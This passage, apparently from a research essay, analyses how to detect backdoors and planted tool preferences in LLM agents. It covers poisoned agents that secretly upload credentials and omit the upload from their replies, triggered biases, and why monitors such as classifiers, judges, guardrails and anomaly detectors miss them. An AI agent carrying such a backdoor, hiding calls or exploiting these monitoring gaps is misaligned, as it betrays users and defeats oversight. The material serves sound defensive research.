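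These models are old now, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour services from their own maker or its close partner. The baseline was the average share of uses that the same services got from three models whose makers have no stake in any of the services tested. In single replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the baseline. When it built a ten-file project as an agent, the gap was 39.2 points. For Amazon's Nova Pro, the gap grew from 12.2 to 30.8 points, and for GPT-5.4 Mini from 7.9 to 18.2.

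An agent's first choice may also influence its later ones. Qwen 3.6 Plus used services from Alibaba, its maker, in the first file of only nine of its 200 projects (4.5%). In those nine, Alibaba's services made up about 78% of its choices in later files that did unrelated jobs. If the first choice causes the later ones, an attacker might need to steer only one step. But nine projects is a small sample, and whatever led the agent to choose Alibaba in the first file could have affected the later files directly.

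### When the poisoned agent looks less biased

How far an agent's tool choices are from an even split is a reasonable measure of unfairness between vendors, but a poor test for a planted preference. If a clean agent strongly favours tool A and an attacker trains it to use tool E instead for many of its jobs, the split can become more even.

| Tool | Even split | Clean agent | Poisoned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
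| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The three distances are:

clean to even: ½ (0.30 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.30

poisoned to even: ½ (0 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.20

poisoned to clean: ½ (0.30 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.30) = 0.30

The attacker has moved 30% of the agent's choices, yet the agent looks fairer than before. The Gini index also makes it look fairer, falling from 0.36 to 0.28. If the attacker had instead swapped the shares of A and E, both measures would have stayed the same, even though 40% of the choices would have moved.

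This may have happened in the pretraining experiment. The target tool's share rose from 0.6% towards the even share of 20%. If the whole gain came from tools that had more than 20%, the model's distance from an even split fell by about 0.12 while the researchers were deliberately creating a preference.

A tester should therefore measure the distance from a clean agent. Chance makes any two samples differ, even when they come from the same agent. With the clean shares above, two batches of 100 independent runs would typically be about 0.10 apart, and two batches of 500 about 0.05. To allow for this, the tester can pool both agents' choices, shuffle the labels showing which agent made each choice, and recalculate the distance. Repeating the shuffle a thousand times shows how often chance alone produces a distance as large as the measured one.

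### Comparison with a matched clean model

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, used a shuffling test of this kind, with a closely related distance, to check whether companies that sell access to a model are serving the one they advertise. They gave each model 20 tasks with several equivalent tools and ran each task 50 times. The test told apart all 630 pairs of 36 ordinary models and never flagged a difference when they compared a model with itself.

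That is impressive for identifying models, but it shows why a tester can't use just any clean model for comparison. If all ordinary models differ measurably from each other, a difference between two models is no evidence that a preference was planted. Even versions of the same model can differ widely. By Wang and colleagues' squared-distance measure, a version of Qwen3 trained for longer reasoning was about 14 times as far from four other versions as they were from each other. Deployment can matter too, since a long customer-service instruction changed the tool calls of one model in five enough for the test to flag it.

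The comparison model must differ from the suspect model only in the suspected cause. A developer who distrusts one supplier's trajectories could replace them with trajectories for the same requests that use the tools in their natural proportions, then train again with the same base model and settings. Training several of these clean models with different random seeds would show how much they vary by chance. If the clean models are all within 0.10 of each other and the suspect model is 0.30 from every one of them, the supplier's data almost certainly caused the difference.

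Such a result still wouldn't show that the supplier intended it. The comparison would also miss a preference planted in the base model, because the suspect and clean models would all inherit it. Someone who has only the finished model might have to accept a substitute like the baseline that Catal and colleagues used. That baseline removes the effect of a service's general popularity, but its three control models differ from Gemini in many ways besides who made them.

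### Dependence on a trigger

A preference that appears only under an odd condition is more suspicious than one that is always present, but it is also easier to miss in the totals. Suppose contracts are 5% of an agent's translation jobs, and the agent uses the attacker's service for all of them, while a clean agent uses it for 10%. The distance between the two agents' distributions of service choices is 0.90 on contracts but only 0.045 over all jobs, about what chance would produce in 500 runs.

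To test a suspected condition, the tester needs to measure how often the suspect agent and the clean agent choose the tool, both with and without the condition. Suppose the suspect uses one service for 80% of contracts and 20% of other texts, and the clean agent uses it for 30% and 20%. The condition raises the suspect's rate by 60 points and the clean agent's by 10, which leaves 50 points that the ordinary effect of contracts doesn't explain. Paired runs make the estimate more precise where the task allows them.

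The clean agent's two rates are necessary because ordinary preferences also depend on conditions, sometimes strange ones. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models most often said Nike when asked to *name* a running-shoe brand and Brooks when asked to *recommend* one. In 26 of the 42 categories, the brand they recommended most often differed from the one they named most often. Models from every major lab behave this way, but someone who tested only one model could mistake the word "recommend" for a trigger.

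Li and colleagues found something similar in tool choice. When a request gave a code repository and its owner separately, Qwen3.7-Plus preferred a tool with a separate field for each, but when the request joined them with a slash, it leaned towards a tool with a single combined field. Amplifying (2026), a research group that follows coding agents, reports that asking the same questions about developer tools in English and Chinese also leads to different choices.

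The tester can also change the beneficiary. If the agent favours one translation company for contracts, the tester can substitute an equally good rival and see whether it gets the same treatment. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to one politician in chat models and used both controls, comparing the models with untrained ones and substituting other politicians.

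All of this requires the tester to guess the condition. Even if the tester finds that the preference doesn't depend on any condition, it could still be planted, because a planted preference can apply to every translation job.

### Swapping names and descriptions

An agent choosing a tool for the first time sees only the tool's name, description, inputs and place in the list, not the service behind it. A tester can therefore find out which of these the preference depends on by swapping them between tools. Suppose the tester swaps the descriptions of two translation services. If the agent's choice follows the description, the wording probably attracted it. If the agent keeps choosing the same name, it has probably learned something about that name, as it would from training examples that repeatedly call the same tool.

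But ordinary models also favor tools with famous names or names that appear often in training text. In *BiasBusters*, swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools reversed their popularity in one group but had hardly any effect in another, even though nobody had planted the preferences there. Wang and colleagues replaced every tool name with a neutral random one and, separately, reworded every description. In both cases, their test still distinguished all 66 pairs of models they tried.

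A planted preference might just as easily disappear in a swap. An attacker could train the agent to respond to a phrase in the description, and the preference would then move with the phrase, as an ordinary response to wording would. Swapping parts of the listing shows what the agent responds to, but not whether that response came from an attacker, a web page or an unlucky sample of examples.

### What training records can settle

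The training data is the most direct evidence of how a preference arose. If 60 of 80 translation examples call one service, a count will reveal the imbalance, and records of where the examples came from may show that one supplier provided all 60. Those records can also connect a preference to a person or a payment, which no experiment on the model can do.

However, a clean count doesn't prove that the data had no influence. Parikh studied three open models with a published version from each stage of training. Direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns which of two answers is better, raised the probability of the commonly recommended brand over the commonly named one by 11 to 24 points. In one of the three models, the change appeared in sampled answers only after the next stage. Yet the data contained almost no brands. A search of 260,000 pairs of answers used for two of the models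 looked for requests for advice about these products, and found that the better answer named the recommended brand three times and the worse answer once. Parikh suspects that the preference came from the models that judged which answers were better. In the one case where a single judging model had rated the data, training moved the trained model's picks 8 points towards the brands that a newer version of the judging model recommends.

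The model's preferences changed even though there was probably no brand deal, so someone searching those 260,000 pairs for signs of one would have found nothing. Records can also be incomplete, and they don't cover changes made to the weights after training, such as Zeng and colleagues' direct edit to seven neurons to plant a command.

### Why choices do not reveal intent

As with the translation agent, an accidental dataset and a planted one produce the same behaviour if their contents are the same. If D is everything that went into an agent's training, then for a fixed training procedure:

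P(choices | D, planted) = P(choices | D, accident)

Observing more choices can therefore help a tester work out what D contained, but not whether anyone intended the result. Evidence of intent has to come either from D, if it contains something an innocent developer would be unlikely to collect, or from outside the model, such as a contract or an email. An 80% preference for one translation service gives little evidence of intent, because many innocent datasets would produce it. Catal and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of intent, even though the models favoured services sold by their makers or their makers' partners.

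### Sellers can change the choice without a backdoor

A company that wants agents to call its tool more often may not need to change their training, because it usually writes the tool's listing. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two OpenAI models pairs of listings that differed in one respect. Adding four kinds of praise together to a tool's description raised the rate at which the models picked it by about 43 percentage points, although no kind had a reliable effect alone. The praise also sometimes led the models to pick tools that couldn't handle the size of the job. Being listed first had a larger effect, about 72 points between otherwise identical tools.

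Praise can also lead models to choose worse options in other settings. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models choices between products, job candidates and research papers in which the best option was only slightly better than the rest. In the shopping task, each weaker product failed one of the buyer's requirements. When they added claims such as strong sales or a famous brand to a weaker option, models including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro often chose it.

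A tester can fairly easily distinguish the effect of a persuasive description from a planted preference by showing the same listings to a matched clean agent. A persuasive description should attract both agents, while a preference planted in one agent's weights should affect only that agent. The result is harder to interpret if the attacker also wrote the listing, since the description could contain a phrase that the poisoned agent was trained to respond to.

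A user who only wants fair treatment of vendors may not need to know whether a preference was planted. Blankenstein and colleagues had a second, smaller model select every tool that could do the job, then picked one at random and showed the agent only that one. For GPT-4.1 mini, the distance from an even choice of tools fell from 0.338 to 0.108. This method should weaken a planted preference as well as an ordinary one, provided the smaller model doesn't share it. It would also ignore good reasons for choosing a particular tool, such as price, and it would not stop a hidden call to another tool that the agent can still reach.

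## What inspecting the path reveals

A monitor that reads an agent's tool calls can catch an upload that leaves the answer unchanged. In published tests, such monitors caught anywhere from almost none of the hidden calls to all of them, depending mostly on how suspicious the call looked and what the monitor compared it with. A monitor has much less evidence when the agent does the job properly with a legitimate tool that the attacker prefers.

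### A fast classifier and a slower judge

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor to catch the hidden upload in their own agents. It checks each call in two stages before the harness runs it. A small classifier rates the call as safe, warning or critical from its contents alone. Critical calls go to a judge, a general-purpose language model that also reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request warrants the call.

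They tested it on 10,007 shell commands from the conversations used to train the poisoned agents. Of these, 6,826 were legitimate and 3,181 were hidden uploads. The last column below is calculated for a more realistic mix, in which one call in 10,000 is malicious.

| Monitor | Hidden calls caught | False-positive rate | Real alarms if 1 call in 10,000 is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 1 in 1,636 |
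| With a 2-billion-parameter judge | 100% | 1.73% | 1 in 174 |
| With GPT-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1 in 68 |
| With a 0.8-billion-parameter judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 1 in 74 |

The judge removes false alarms. On its own, the classifier flagged 1,116 legitimate calls. Some were harmless, such as listing the files a program has open. Others, such as installing a scheduled job, would be alarming if the user hadn't asked for them. The 2-billion-parameter judge cut the false alarms to about 118. A judge can't catch uploads that the classifier missed, and it can wrongly clear flagged ones. The smallest judge did this twice. In one case, its output falsely stated that the call involved no credentials or outside destination, when it involved both.

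The 100% detection rate is weak evidence for the classifier because all 3,181 uploads are the same command. The classifier reads only the command, so it gave every copy the same score, and the result amounts to one success in one trial. At 95% confidence, one success rules out only detection rates below 5% across different payloads. The judge was tested more fully because each copy came in a different conversation, and the 2-billion-parameter model rejected the upload in all of them.

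This payload was also fairly easy to recognise. The classifier's training data did not include the exact command, but it covered credential theft as a category of critical call. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how consistently the monitor detects one payload, not how many kinds of payload it can detect.

### How many alarms are real

Let π be the share of calls that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

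πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If 1 in 10,000 calls is corrupted (π), and the detector flags every corrupted call (d = 100%) and 1.73% of clean ones (f), then 10,000 calls produce one real alarm and about 173 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 174 is real. If false alarms are independent, an agent that makes 50 calls per session would set off at least one in about 58% of sessions. If every alarm asks the user for approval, the user will nearly always be right to approve, and may soon stop reading the requests.

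The proportion depends heavily on the trigger. Once the year reaches 2026, the *SilentCall* agents add the upload to almost every request. If half of all calls are uploads, 98% of alarms are real, and the same command appears repeatedly. The figure of 1 in 10,000 better suits a backdoor with a rare trigger, such as an unusual phrase in a document.

The monitor would also be faster in ordinary use than in the test. With the 2-billion-parameter judge, it added an average of 520 milliseconds per call in the test. Nearly a third of the test calls were malicious, so 43% of all calls went to the judge. If almost all calls were legitimate, only about 16% would go to the judge, and the average delay would fall to roughly 200 milliseconds.

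### Checking a model before the trigger appears

A runtime monitor can act only once the agent tries to make the hidden call. Pallakonda and colleagues also tested ways to find the backdoor before anyone uses the agent. Alignment benchmarks failed to detect it, but two other methods separated the poisoned models from the clean ones.

One method is to sample from the model at a high *temperature*, which makes its choices more random. A temperature of T changes the probability of each possible next word from its ordinary value p to one proportional to p^(1/T). If, without the trigger, the model ordinarily has a 0.1% chance of starting the hidden call and a 99.9% chance of doing something else, a temperature of 2 raises the chance of starting the call to about 3%.

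On requests without the trigger, the poisoned models made the hidden call at most 0.6% of the time under greedy decoding, but between 2.1% and 4.1% of the time at a temperature of 2. The clean models never made it. A tester therefore doesn't need to know the trigger to detect the backdoor.

The tester needs a way to recognise the call, and in this experiment the researchers searched for an upload they had planted themselves. They suggest that their classifier could recognise it instead, but the classifier flags 16% of legitimate calls, which would swamp a signal of 2 to 4%. Even the monitor with the 2-billion-parameter judge has a false-positive rate close to that signal. A tester could look for one unexplained destination that recurs across unrelated requests, since false alarms would seldom produce that pattern, but the researchers didn't try this.

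The other method compares weights. A model hub trains a clean model with the suspect model's training recipe and measures how much each model's weights differ from the original model's. Pallakonda and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers. They calculated it for the weights in each part of the network and took the highest value. The poisoned model's value was 2.2 times the clean model's at 4 billion parameters and 1.46 times at 8 billion.

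Some of that difference came from longer training, because the poisoned models had twice as many examples. With the number of updates matched, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25, and the second is below the researchers' suggested cut-off of 1.3. The matched comparison is still uneven because the learning rate declined over each run and the poisoned model was only halfway through its run, so its updates had been larger on average. There was also only one clean model of each size, so nobody knows how much this statistic varies between clean models. The method looks promising, but there is much less evidence for it than for the high-temperature test.

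Another weight-based detector, Watch the Weights, did worse in Boisvert and colleagues' tests. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights, then flags tasks on which the model's internal activity aligns unusually strongly with those directions. It flagged every poisoned task, but also 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all of the harmless WebArena ones, so it barely distinguished poisoned tasks from harmless ones. The researchers blame the data used to set the normal range, which was mostly generic tool use and made ordinary airline tasks look unusual.

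### Guardrails that let the leak through

Boisvert and colleagues also ran their poisoned agents under two off-the-shelf guardrails, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian. Each guardrail inspected what the agent read and what it did, and ended the task if it found something malicious. These are the attack success rates in the main tests:

| How the backdoor got in | Benchmark | No guardrail | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
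|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | τ-Bench | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned examples | WebArena | 100% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Poisoned environment | τ-Bench | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | WebArena | 91.7% | 84.6% | 92.7% |

The guardrails did better in a few other tests. When the 3-billion-parameter shop agent worked on airline bookings, LlamaFirewall lowered the attack success rate from 55% to 37% at the highest poisoning ratio. It gave no such protection with the 7-billion-parameter agent.

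The researchers attribute these guardrails' failures to evaluating inputs and outputs in isolation, when whether an action is malicious usually depends on the user's goal and on what came before. A shop's agent may have good reason to send a customer's address to an outside service, such as a courier. But sending it is a leak if the customer only asked to exchange a puzzle, and a guardrail that checks the tool call without the conversation can't distinguish the two cases.

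Missing context can't be the whole explanation, though. In the poisoned-environment tests, the trigger openly instructs the agent to hand over data. A filter could recognise that instruction without knowing what the user wanted, and LlamaFirewall was running one designed to detect planted instructions. Its other two filters checked for insecure code and hidden characters, while Granite Guardian's checked for jailbreaks and harmful or unethical content. None of these filters checked whether data was going somewhere it shouldn't.

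The *SilentCall* classifier also reads calls in isolation, and it caught every upload. It was checking for the right behavior, and that behavior was easier to recognize. Few legitimate tasks involve sending a machine's credentials to unfamiliar storage, whereas a shop's agent handles customer data all day. Context helped in that experiment by removing about nine-tenths of the false alarms. The two studies are consistent if an isolated check can catch a blatant call, though with many false alarms, but has little evidence to use when the call resembles ordinary work.

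The hidden call that Zhang and Pei planted is of the second kind because it looks like an online documentation lookup. A judge that reads the conversation might detect that the lookup includes the user's personal details, but the *SilentCall* monitor has not been tested on this.

Screening the training data for poisoned examples worked no better than inspecting the live agent. Boisvert and colleagues screened their data with four guardrail models, and none caught more than 8% of the malicious examples. The model that caught the most also flagged 52% of the harmless τ-Bench data, because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers in the shop records. Trajectories from the poisoned web environment contained the planted instructions, and one model caught 69% of these trajectories with no false alarms. It still missed about 380 poisoned examples, more than the smallest number that had any effect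 in the earlier tests.

### Searching for unusual thoughts

Another approach ignores what a call does and looks for signs that the model is in an unusual state. Yang and colleagues tried this in 2024 with DAN, a detector that four of them had helped to design for text classifiers. It takes the model's internal representation h of a piece of text and measures how far it lies from the representations of clean text. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

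√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ is the average clean representation and Σ describes how clean representations vary. A departure counts for more in a direction in which clean texts hardly vary.

They applied it to the thoughts of their backdoored shopping agents and set its threshold to wrongly reject 5% of clean samples. The table gives the share of poisoned samples it missed. The ranges cover two ways of turning a thought into a single representation.

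| Attack | Defender doesn't know which step to check | Defender knows which step to check |
|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | 95–96% | 83–91% |
| Observation-Attack | 100% | 100% |

A detector that flagged 5% of samples at random would miss 95% of the poisoned ones, so most of these results are no better than chance. DAN ranked poisoned samples as somewhat more unusual than clean ones on average, but too few crossed the threshold. Yang and colleagues explain that the planted part is a short phrase inside a long thought, and that a model's thoughts already vary widely.

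The researchers did not run DAN on Thought-Attack, which they expected to be harder to catch. They are probably right, because the translation agent learned from genuine records of a tool working correctly. Its thoughts about Translate_v3 should look like any other agent's, so there may be no anomaly to measure.

*BackdoorAgent* reports similarly poor results from checking word probabilities. In a single reply from a backdoored model, the attacker's words can stand out because the model gives them unusually high probabilities. In agents, the difference was small and inconsistent, even when the backdoor controlled what the agent did. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that detectors designed for agents are still scarce.

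### Comparing the request, the thought and the action

ReAgent, from *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, is one of the few detectors built for agents. It uses two checks to look for contradictions within a trajectory.

At each step, the model compares its thought with its action. If the thought is "I need to find the file" and the action deletes a directory, the check fails. After the task, the model rereads all its thoughts, reconstructs the request it seems to have been following, and compares that with the user's request. If the thoughts mention deleting a directory, the reconstructed request will probably include a deletion that the user didn't ask for.

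The attacker therefore leaves a contradiction either way. If the backdoor changes only the action, the action contradicts the thought before it. If it changes the thought as well, both contradict the request. The paper reports tests of both versions on three tasks, with GPT-3.5-Turbo and two open-weight models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The ranges cover all three models and both versions.

| Task | Planted action | Attacks missed | False-positive rate |
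|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | deletes text files | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | deletes rows | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | buys Adidas sneakers | 10–48% | 12–24% |

The general-purpose defences in the same tests did far worse, mostly missing more than half of the attacks and often over 90%. In one comparison, requiring the model to explain its verdicts cut the false-positive rate from 38% to 6%.

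The ReAgent paper gives no results for Thought-Attack. One of its backdoors has a similar name, "thought-action", but its malicious behaviour appears in both the thought and the action. All the planted actions in the paper's tests delete something or change what the user buys. The paper counts an attack as successful whether or not the user's task is completed correctly, so its figures don't show how ReAgent performs when the final result is correct.

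In the shopping task, the backdoor makes the agent favour Adidas. The paper lists this among its limitations, since buying Adidas sneakers is consistent with a request for sneakers. Even so, ReAgent caught between 52% and 90% of these purchases, apparently because the request it reconstructed mentioned Adidas and the user's didn't. But a clean agent also has to choose a brand and may mention it in its thoughts. That may be part of why false positives are highest on this task, although the paper attributes false positives to small differences in wording, such as "below $40" becoming "within my price range".

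For the translation agent, the checks would probably find nothing useful. The thought is to use Translate_v3, the action calls it, and the reconstructed request is to translate a paragraph. If the reconstruction included the tool's name, a strict check would flag it, but it would also flag a clean agent for naming its tool.

A hidden upload should be easier to detect, because a thought about reading a server's log doesn't match an action that also sends out passwords. ReAgent might still fail to stop it, for two reasons. It makes the comparison with the user's request only after the task ends, when the data has already been sent. It also relies on the backdoored model to do the checking. The *SilentCall* agents had learned to leave the upload out of their replies, and they might leave it out of a self-check too. A separate judge that runs before each call, like the one Pallakonda and colleagues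 used, avoids both problems.

### When every call looks right

None of these studies tested its detector on an agent that swaps one legitimate tool for another, so what follows is inference. A swap is hard to detect when a clean agent would often make the same call. A clean agent almost never uploads passwords to an unknown server, so one such upload can be nearly conclusive evidence that something is wrong. But suppose a backdoored agent uses Translate_v3 for 80% of translations and a clean agent uses it for 30%. One call to Translate_v3 then multiplies the odds of a backdoor by only about 2.7, and a monitor that flagged every such call would raise a false alarm on 30% of the clean agent's translations. Giving the judge the conversation doesn't help, because the user asked for a translation and the call provides one.

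| | Hidden upload | Substituted translation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Is the call suspicious by itself? | often | no |
| Does the request need a call like it? | no | yes |
| Do clean agents make the same call? | almost never | regularly |
| Evidence needed | one call, with its conversation | many jobs, with a clean agent for comparison |

The evidence does build up over many jobs. If the agent uses Translate_v3 for 16 of 20 translations, the odds of a backdoor rise by a factor of

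(0.8 / 0.3)¹⁶ × (0.2 / 0.7)⁴ ≈ 44,000.

Twenty ordinary calls together can therefore provide more evidence than one odd-looking call. The calculation assumes that the jobs are independent and that the tester knows both rates. The log also has to record which tools were available for each job. The result shows only that the agent's preference differs from the clean agent's. Determining whether someone planted that preference requires the comparisons in the previous section.

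Research on a related problem also suggests that short records are not enough. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) models each user's or agent's usual pattern of tool calls and looks for departures from it. Single runs in its test environment had only three to five calls, too few for such a model, so the researchers joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. Even then, the detector did not start scoring until the 20th event.

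That method looks for changes in behaviour, such as when a different user takes over partway through a session. It might flag the *SilentCall* agents on the day their date trigger arrives. But a preference for one translation service is present from the first job, so it would look normal against the agent's own history. Detecting it requires a baseline from a clean agent.

Comparing records across many jobs also reveals favouritism late. In the example, the favoured service has already received 16 documents by the twentieth translation. A rule that lists which services may receive confidential text works from the first call, but it can't stop the agent from favouring a service on the list.
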